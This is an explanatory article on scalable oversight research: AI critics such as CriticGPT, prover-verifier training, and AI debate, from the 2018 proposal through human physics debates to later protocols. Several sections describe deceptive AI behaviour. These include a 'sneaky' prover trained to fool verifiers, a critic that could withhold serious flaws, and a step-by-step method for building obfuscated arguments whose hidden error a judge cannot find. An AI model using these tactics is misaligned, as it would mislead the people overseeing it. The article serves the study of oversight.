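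McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts directly in an experiment they describe in an appendix. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw. The critic was also an early version. Even so, this experiment is closer to the labeller's actual job than counting bugs is.

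In another test, the critic looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique. Reviewers agreed in 24% of these cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second labellers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic could therefore help developers find labels worth rechecking. But the reviewers saw only answers that the critic had flagged, so the difference does not show how much the critiques improved their judgment. False criticisms may also have persuaded some reviewers.

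### Solutions written to be checked

Another approach is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried this with grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

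The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a verifier, a model about a thousandth of its size. The training had several rounds, each with two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that do so.

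The ideal result is complete and sound. Completeness means the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models can only approximate this ideal. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and the verifier did not become harder to fool when it was as large as the prover.

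In the main human test, 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgments, again with 45 seconds per solution. Half the solutions were correct. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after later rounds of training. By the end of training, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. The method therefore mainly prevented solutions from becoming harder to check as the model improved. The helpful prover was less accurate than the model rewarded only for right answers, and the researchers call this gap a legibility tax.

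The sneaky prover also improved. In one late example, it divided 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounded up to four gallons and worked out the cost correctly from there. In a pilot study, people got worse at judging such solutions over successive rounds. But the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to create flawed answers for training critics.

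The method needs problems with known answers for training. The researchers tested it on only one easy dataset, so it is unclear whether training on checkable problems would make a model's other answers clearer too.

### AI reviewers in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies support the claim that AI critics find errors people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the code behind a paper, which they thought a human reviewer would not do. One said that if the AI was right about the code, the paper's core data were wrong.

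The scientists could not always confirm such criticisms themselves. One checked some of them with another AI system, Claude Code. Another thought a criticism about a missing check was probably right, but had not read all the code and could not rule out that the check was elsewhere. A critique of a faulty line shows the reader where to look, but confirming that something is missing may require searching the whole program.

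Software developers seem to find AI suggestions less useful than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, a significantly lower share than for changes that human reviewers suggested. Developers also turn down valid suggestions that are not worth the trouble, so the other 83.4% were not necessarily wrong.

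Checking AI help also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI system wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking those too. The delay disappeared when the system collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author.

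Critiques may also make labellers agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four ratings, though one paper is too little evidence to tell. For RLHF, shared errors are worse than scattered ones, because a reward model can learn a consistent mistake. McAleese and colleagues give this as a reason that finding more bugs might not lead to a better-trained model.

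A person who cannot grade an answer may still be able to criticise it usefully. Jin, Li and colleagues tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), using a weak model in place of the person. A stronger model answered a question, read the weak model's critique and revised its answer. On a test of following instructions, the stronger model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts on 77.8% of tasks without critiques and 90.8% with them. But it still reached 88.0% when the researchers chose critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the chance to revise. The quality of the critique mattered more on graduate-level science questions, where the score was 83.8% without critiques, 92.4% with the best ones and 83.3% with the worst.

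### Invented flaws, withheld flaws and the missing reply

A critic's mistakes depend partly on how it is rewarded. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained critics on mathematics problems by having another model revise its answers in response to the critiques. When the critic's reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, it became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. The researchers then tried giving the critic 1 point when a wrong answer became right and only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. With this reward, the other model corrected more errors but also changed more correct answers to wrong ones.

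They solved this by rewarding the critic first for judging correctly whether the original answer was right, and only later for improving it as well. In one comparison, the resulting critic judged 82.8% of answers correctly, against 69.3% for the best alternative. The accuracy of the revised answers rose much less, from 46.1% to 48.6%. This training requires an answer key. The experiments tested how well models revised their answers but did not test how well people judged them.

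Even a critic that is good at spotting errors may not report them all. Current models sometimes miss a serious flaw while objecting to something else. In a test of five Python functions from *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a very small study, Claude reviewed one function five times. Each time it questioned an assumption about sorting, missed the planted bug in the interpolation method and declared the code correct. A dishonest critic could deliberately leave out a serious flaw and win the labeller's trust with several true but minor criticisms.

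When a critic invents a flaw, the labeller can at least check it, but no other model is there to defend the answer. When CriticGPT complained that the "/safedir" program could only read files, a second model could have replied that the request did not ask for anything more. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a single critique may be much weaker than a procedure with several exchanges, such as debate. If the critic withheld a flaw, though, the defender's reply would not reveal it, and the labeller would need another model with a reason to look for it.

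## The 2018 proposal: two AI systems debate before a human judge

In a debate, a second model can answer each criticism and has a reason to do so. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that debate grew out of Christiano's search for ways to break hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly. Language models were then too weak to hold a debate, so the case for the method rested on theory, one small experiment with images and some informal games between people.

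The proposal starts from the problem that a critique may itself have a subtle flaw, which calls for another critic, and so on. In a debate, the two systems can keep answering each other's arguments until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

### The game and how it trains a model

The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
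3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty. This makes the game zero-sum, so neither debater can gain by helping the other.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped the debate earlier might have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the express service.

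The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of every destination. This is enough if each side always makes its best available move, because if Bob's best objection to Alaska fails, his weaker ones would have failed too. For the same reason, Alice loses if she switches to Hawaii, since she has given up defending her first answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. Judges may need explicit instructions to follow this rule, because speakers in ordinary competitive debating lose marks for leaving points unanswered.

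The debaters learn through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. After each debate, training makes the winner's answer and arguments more likely and the loser's less likely. The opponent improves at the same rate, so a lie that wins early in training may fail later. People cannot judge every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts, as in RLHF.

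Debate is necessary during training because the reward for an answer depends on how well it survives an opponent's attack. A model that has learned to win should therefore open with answers it can defend. After training, developers can stop the game after step 2 and show users only the answer. This saves time, but users have to trust that training worked, because no opponent has challenged the answer they receive. They could still ask for a debate on an important question.

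The debaters in this game choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues had one debater argue honestly and the other lie. If the honest debater can beat any liar, a model that plays to win should choose to be honest without being told to.

### Why debaters might prefer honesty

The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will be honest in every Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own.

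Suppose, to simplify, that each debater either tells the truth or lies, and that a liar beats an honest opponent in 30% of debates. Two debaters with the same strategy each win half the time.

| | Against an honest opponent | Against a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by telling the truth | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of winning by lying | 30% | 50% |

A debater does better by being honest, whether the opponent is honest or lying, even though this judge is wrong in almost a third of debates between an honest debater and a liar. If liars won 60% of those debates, lying would work better. The better choice depends on how often the best available lie succeeds, not on how often lies succeed on average.

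*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, another 2018 paper, questions whether the central claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Even if every equilibrium is honest, training may not reach one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the model might prevent this. The researchers also hope that debate will produce models about as capable as those trained without safety measures, since developers would otherwise have a reason not to use it.

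*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later set a formal standard for success, which requires the model that proposes answers to get almost all questions right in every equilibrium.

### How much a limited judge could decide

To estimate how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The time needed to try every setting of a row of on/off switches grows faster, because each extra switch doubles the work. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and 60 have more than a billion billion.

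| Help for the judge | Questions the judge can decide | Name of the class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Those the judge can work out in polynomial time | P | Does this proposed solution to a logic puzzle meet every condition? |
| One model that supplies evidence | Those where a "yes" has evidence that the judge can check in polynomial time | NP | Does the puzzle have a solution? |
| Two debaters who play perfectly | Those a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win in a game of Go with a turn limit? |

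The second row is like RLHF, which works only if people can recognise a good answer. In the Go example, a single model would have trouble proving that the first player can force a win, because it might have to list a response to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent. Two debaters can play the game instead. If the first player can force a win, a debater who goes first and plays perfectly will win whatever the other debater tries, and the judge only has to check that the debaters followed the rules and count the score.

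The general argument works the same way. Any question *q* in PSPACE can be written in the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", the *x*'s are the debaters' statements and *H* is the judge's verdict, with 1 for "yes". In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. If the formula is true, Alice can always win. If it is false, Bob can.

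Mathematicians believe that PSPACE contains many problems outside NP, though nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The analogy suggests that a judge's limits need not cap what a model can learn, provided that both debaters play perfectly and the judge never makes a mistake.

### Settling a sum by checking one number

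A short debate can settle a long calculation. For example, Alice says that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,010, but the true total is 50,000. Bob knows the true total, but the judge does not have time to add up the list.

The judge asks Alice for the total of each half. The two totals must add up to 50,010, or the judge will see the mistake immediately, so at least one of them must be false. Bob identifies a false one, and Alice splits that half in two.

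| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | Her totals for the two halves | The half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 50,010 | 24,900 and 25,110 | Second |
| 2 | 512 | 25,110 | 12,610 and 12,500 | First |
| 3 | 256 | 12,610 | 6,200 and 6,410 | Second |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 2 | 107 | 62 and 45 | First |

After ten rounds, Alice and Bob are disputing whether one number in the list is 62. The judge looks at the list, finds 52 and declares Bob the winner. The judge has checked ten additions and one number. If Alice's original total had been right, she could have given the true total at every step, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct number.

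Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of about a million numbers would take 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers up to a very large limit, where the judge only has to add and subtract a few totals and test whether a single number is prime. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved more generally that any question an efficient debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which the judge reads only a tiny part of the transcript. The amount the judge reads grows with the logarithm of the question's length, much as the number of rounds does with the length of the list.

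The method requires Bob to know which half is wrong. If he cannot tell, he may pursue the correct half and lose. The same problem underlies the obfuscated arguments that later appeared in debates between people. The judge must also be reliable, because a 2% chance of error on each of the 11 checks gives about a 20% chance of at least one mistake. Alice can raise that chance by placing the false number where the judge is most likely to misread it.

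Many questions cannot be divided so neatly. The judge can check that two halves of a sum add up to the total, but there may be no agreed rule for combining several pieces of evidence about a medical treatment. Random simulations are also a problem for debate. Suppose Alice has to simulate 1,000 coin tosses and reports 1,000 heads. This result is almost impossible, but Bob cannot point to a false step because any one toss could have come up heads. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem but had no natural debate protocol that would solve it.

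Later theorems offer stronger guarantees. For example, in the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each digit. The two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. They could not change a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could reveal ones that made a 5 look like an 8.

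The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. They then tried two versions of the debate. In one, both sides had to name their digit at the start, and the judge chose between those two digits. In the other, the liar didn't name a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
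|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, so the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. The large benefit of commitment therefore came from preventing the liar from changing its answer. The sum example depends on the same rule, since Alice would never lose if she could revise her total whenever Bob found a mistake.

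Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

The experiment shows that the honest debater can win when both sides play well, but it doesn't show that training would produce debaters that play this well. The debaters were a search program rather than trained models. The program tried thousands of continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat, because nobody chose them to be informative.

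A later version of the experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compared debate with open consultancy, where the lone model also chose which parts of the image to reveal. The judge saw four of the 36 squares in each image, across six sets of images. With the first judge, which was trained on random squares, the lone model's answers became less accurate the harder it searched for convincing evidence, because it found squares that misled the judge. Debate did not have this problem, and at full search strength its answers were 4.8 to 22.9% more accurate than the lone model's. But it was never more than 2.9% more accurate than a much simpler method, which was roughly to combine the judge's guesses from many random selections of squares.

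When the researchers then trained judges on the kind of evidence each protocol produced, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. In this setting, an opponent seems mainly to have protected a judge who did not expect anyone to choose the evidence strategically. The results give little support to the idea that debate helped the judge solve harder problems, though they come from small images and might not apply to arguments in words.

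### The informal trial with cats and dogs

To test debate with human judges, Irving and colleagues built a website where two people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They could write anything they liked and draw rectangles to show the judge where things were. Each could also reveal one pixel, which was guaranteed to be genuine.

In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the image shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details to support his story until the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and Alice reveals it. One pixel is enough because any false claim about a colour gives the opponent a chance to win. The judge can accept as true any claim that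 Bob does not use his pixel to challenge.

Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won, but they give no figures and describe the games as informal. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post announcing the proposal, adds that they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. People find it hard to invent a detailed, consistent lie quickly, but a capable AI system might not, so part of the honest player's advantage could disappear. Revealing a pixel also can settle only disputes about colour. If both players agree that a patch is brown but disagree about whether it is an ear or a collar, the judge needs some other fact to decide between them.

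### Conditions under which truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified debate to find out when optimal play leads to the right answer. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads there. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and each debater reveals one fact per round. Debaters can choose which facts to reveal but cannot lie about them, because the judge could check and punish any lie. The judge starts with accurate expectations about the world and updates them correctly on each fact, but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it.

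Such a debate promotes truth if it has at least as many rounds as there are facts that matter, because the honest debater can then reveal them all without the opponent's help. With even one round fewer, the result can be completely wrong.

Debate fails on some kinds of question, such as whether several things are all true. Suppose the judge wants to know whether all 20 parts of a machine passed inspection, and initially thinks each part had an even chance of passing. In fact, they all passed. The honest debater reveals one pass per round, while the opponent brings up irrelevant facts. After ten rounds, the judge knows that ten parts passed but still puts the chance that the other ten did at 1 in 1,024, so the debater who says "no" wins easily if the debate stops there. Even after 19 rounds, the chance that all 20 passed is only 50%.

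This failure depends on the model's narrow rules. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, Alice could say that every part had passed and challenge Bob to name one that had not. The judge would then need to check only that part. A more suspicious judge might also wonder why Bob never revealed a failed part. Kovařík and Carey agree that general claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can test, seem critical to debate's success, but they left such claims for future work.

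The proposal's other failing cases have more to do with how a debate unfolds. If the question is whether an odd or even number of parts passed, a single missing result can reverse the answer, so the judge may stay undecided or keep changing sides until the last result appears. A dishonest debater can also exhaust the judge's patience with misleading points that each take several replies to explain away.

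Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the judge starts out undecided, each argument doubles the odds in favour of one side, and the honest debater has ten arguments while the liar has three. After three rounds, the odds are still even. After five, they are 4 to 1 for the truth, a probability of 80%, because the liar has run out of useful arguments. After ten, they are 128 to 1. The judge therefore gets close to the right answer before hearing everything, and the remaining error depends on how much evidence each side has left.

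The same is true when the judge knows that further details can matter only a little. Kovařík and Carey analyse a case with a list of facts, each of which can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. Each argument reveals one more binary digit of one fact. If *L* is the most that the answer can vary, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L* divided by 2 to the power of √*N*, with the square root rounded down. The error is therefore at most *L*/8 after nine rounds and *L*/32 after 25.

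A debate can also favour truth when the judge has time for only a few arguments, as long as the right side has many more to choose from. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which two economists present a politician with historical cases for and against raising the minimum wage. One has 32 genuine cases and the other has eight, so both can produce the four that the politician has time to check. The politician can still learn who has more by publishing a random ranking of all possible cases and choosing the economist whose best case ranks higher. If each submits only one case, the economist with 32 wins 80% of the time. This works only if the number of valid arguments is a good guide to who is right, so a liar with many true but misleading facts could exploit it.

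Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting a failing debate, without knowing the right answer, by checking how much the result depends on who speaks last. In the six-pixel MNIST games without commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when the liar went first and 67.4% when the honest player went first. With commitment, the difference fell from about 14 percentage points to three, and the honest player won more often in either position.

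## Human debates on physics puzzles and the problem of obfuscated arguments

In the photograph game, a debater could settle a dispute by revealing a pixel. Most expert arguments have no equivalent, so in late 2019 a team at OpenAI tried debate on physics puzzles, with people playing the debaters. *Writeup*, a 2020 forum post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team changed the rules each time the dishonest side found a way to win. They eventually found a tactic they could not stop, the obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate.

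### The puzzles and the target

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. The judges knew less physics than the debaters.

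The team originally planned to show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They would compare the workers' accuracy with how accurate they were before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the researchers switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Debate remained unreliable even when these judges spent about an hour on it.

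The team then set a higher target for judges, who should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes and colleagues wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown. The high target also let the team spot failures quickly, without collecting hundreds of verdicts.

### Evasion, and debates that narrow to one claim

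In the early debates, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The liar often ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with a new question. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice were denser in some places. The liar asked what "varying" density meant and then changed the subject. Judges found it hard to keep track of which points the debaters had answered.

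The team responded with recursion, which means repeating the same procedure on a smaller and smaller part of the argument:

1. Both debaters support their answers at the same time, with two to four short claims each.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater accepts or disputes the objections to their own argument.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round.
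5. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches its limit on rounds, the judge decides the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

To make the test harder, the team let the liar choose the objection in step 4. They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A judge could then accept anything both sides agreed on and rule against a debater caught lying, without comparing two long arguments.

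Under these rules, a liar could still make several true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, which left the honest debater with no false claim to dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the solution, which was to add a question to every round asking which answer was better, given the claims made. The honest debater could make that question the subject of the next round. The debaters also began arguing about which of two answers was better instead of whether statements were true, because some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

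Another tactic was to keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. The team therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject.

### Shifting definitions, and cross-examination

Recursion also made it easier for a dishonest debater to shift the meaning of an ambiguous word. Suppose a liar claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the honest debater disputes the second count, the liar says that "between" includes 5, so 5 and 7 both count. If the honest debater objects that this counts 5 twice, the liar says that "between" excludes 5. Each reply sounds reasonable to a judge who sees only one part of the dispute.

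In the iceberg debates, the liar claimed that when the trapped air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower, its displacement would increase and water would spill over the side. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement does not, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain this and often failed. Judges could not simply rule against a debater for being ambiguous, because honest debaters were also ambiguous.

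The team's answer was cross-examination. In the ideal version, the system saves a copy of each debater whenever they make a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the most convenient definition. The honest debater can then respond in one of three ways:

- **The copy says "only the ice":** attack the step from the iceberg's displacement to the spill.
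- **The copy says "the ice and the air":** attack the claim that displacement increases.
- **Different copies give different answers:** show the judge the contradiction.

The debaters can do the questioning outside the main debate and show the judge only the answers they need.

People cannot be copied, so the team needed substitutes for copying a debater. In one version, when a debater gave an unexpected answer, both players could go back to the original statement and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a player who was losing could keep going back. In another version, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question.

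In theory, cross-examination expands the class of questions debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose supporting evidence may be far too long for anyone to read. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical benefit may be very small.

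### An error that neither debater can find

A puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes showed the limits of real debaters. Barnes played both sides. She was confident that, without friction, the water from both pipes would travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and that its water would travel further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

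She could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine, but then the judge would have had to decide which of two unfamiliar physics arguments was stronger, which the rules were meant to avoid.

A made-up example shows why recursion does not help. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check only one. If the honest debater knows which step is false, ten rounds of halving lead the judge to it, as in the sum example.

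If the honest debater has no idea where the error is, they have a 1 in 2 chance of choosing the correct half each time. The chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, about the same as the 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error by picking a single step at random. If the judge accepts any argument in which the check finds no error, the dishonest debater wins about 999 of every 1,000 debates, so training would reward arguments of this kind.

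| What the honest debater knows | False steps out of 1,000 | Steps the judge checks | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error is | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Only that there is an error | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Only that there is an error | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| Only that there is an error | 1 | 900 | 90% |
| Only that there are many errors | 100 | 22 | About 90% |

Random checks are useful in the case in the last row, where a conclusion rests on so many separate pieces of support that it is wrong only if many of the steps are wrong. If such a conclusion is wrong, a few checks will probably find an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is robust in this way or short enough to check. If there is time to check nearly every step, debate adds little, because the debaters could write out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human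 judge could check them.

This greatly weakens the theoretical case for debate. If the debaters have limited computing power, debate can reliably decide only the questions in a class called MA, rather than all of those in PSPACE. MA is similar to NP, the class for a judge who receives evidence from a single model, except that the judge may use random checks and has a small chance of error.

### How to hide an error

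A liar can construct such an argument without knowing where its error is. Suppose the liar wants to defend a false claim, F. The liar picks another statement, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, so they cannot both be true. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true under the rules of formal logic. Neither debater knows whether A is true, so neither knows which claim to attack.

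The liar can then use the same trick to defend each claim with two more. Exactly one claim at the bottom of the argument is false, however many times the liar does this. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, about as many as in the table's argument.

In a physics debate, the statements also have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano suggest that the liar choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After several such choices, the liar is either defending something true or has assumed enough false things to support the false answer easily. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

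### Why judges cannot just distrust these arguments

The judge cannot safely reject a long argument just because the opponent insists that it contains an error but cannot say where. A liar can make the same complaint about a sound argument. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, one debater says it is reliable, the other says it has an error somewhere, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

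Suppose the judge initially thinks it equally likely that a 1,000-step argument is sound or has one hidden error. After checking 100 steps and finding no error, the judge should be only about 53% confident that the argument is sound. Accepting arguments that pass this check would let through most of the flawed ones, while rejecting them would throw out all the sound ones.

This matters because honest arguments were often long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics answers. In one pair of argument trees, each tree had about 30 points when it was less than half complete. Where the debaters finally disagreed, the largest difference was between one side being almost certain and the other giving a probability of 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is a lot to ask of someone who knows little physics.

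Sometimes the honest debater can explain why one argument is more trustworthy. Barnes and Christiano give an example about RSA-2048, a huge number whose factors are unknown. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that the number is not prime. The liar picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, because a reliable way to tell would make it possible to find the factors.

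The judge could still learn that the test's proof is much easier to check than the factors are to find. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that it is sound, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. In physics, an expert may distrust an approach only because similar approaches have gone wrong on many other problems. That experience is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can check.

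A commenter on the post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that the version of an argument that a human can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short, which is why researchers wanted recursion.

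Later theoretical work, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tries to remove the liar's advantage under extra assumptions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the problem as an area of active research.

### Small trials without AI debaters

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work, in which people pretended to be AI models and tried to exploit the rules. The team was looking for weaknesses, so it kept changing the rules instead of running many debates under one set. The two posts describe failures and possible fixes, but give no figures for how often debate worked or obfuscated arguments won.

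Judges recruited through the site Positly also often made poor judgments, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team began accepting only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This made it more likely that a debate failed because of the rules and the difficulty of the physics rather than because of a careless judge.

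Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors, so some of the arguments these debaters failed to refute may not have been especially hard to refute. AI debaters might be better at finding such errors, but also at hiding them. Barnes told Filan that even if people had failed to beat the final rules, that would not have given strong assurance that the rules were safe for training powerful AI systems.

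Obfuscated arguments may also be less of a problem for other kinds of questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not find them to be a significant obstacle in human debates about short stories. Their debaters could quote the text as evidence, and judges could ask for clarification, neither of which was part of the structured physics debates.

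## Debate protocols with mathematical guarantees

Researchers later designed debate protocols that give the debaters different jobs, to try to prevent obfuscated arguments. They proved that honesty is the better strategy under certain assumptions. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out the whole argument so that the other can check every step. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Other researchers have tried to do without an opponent.

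### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In the Go example, this means finding a winning move in every position, which could take more steps than any computer can perform. A real debater might therefore lose even when it is telling the truth.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set stricter requirements:

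- The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, not much more than it would need to do the task alone.
- This must hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.
- The judge must do far less work than the debaters, and the number of human judgements should not grow with the length of the task.

The task is a set of written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. For example, a researcher might want to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions could be to search for studies, leave out any with clearly flawed methods, and combine the rest statistically. A person could follow these instructions but would have to judge the methods of every study.

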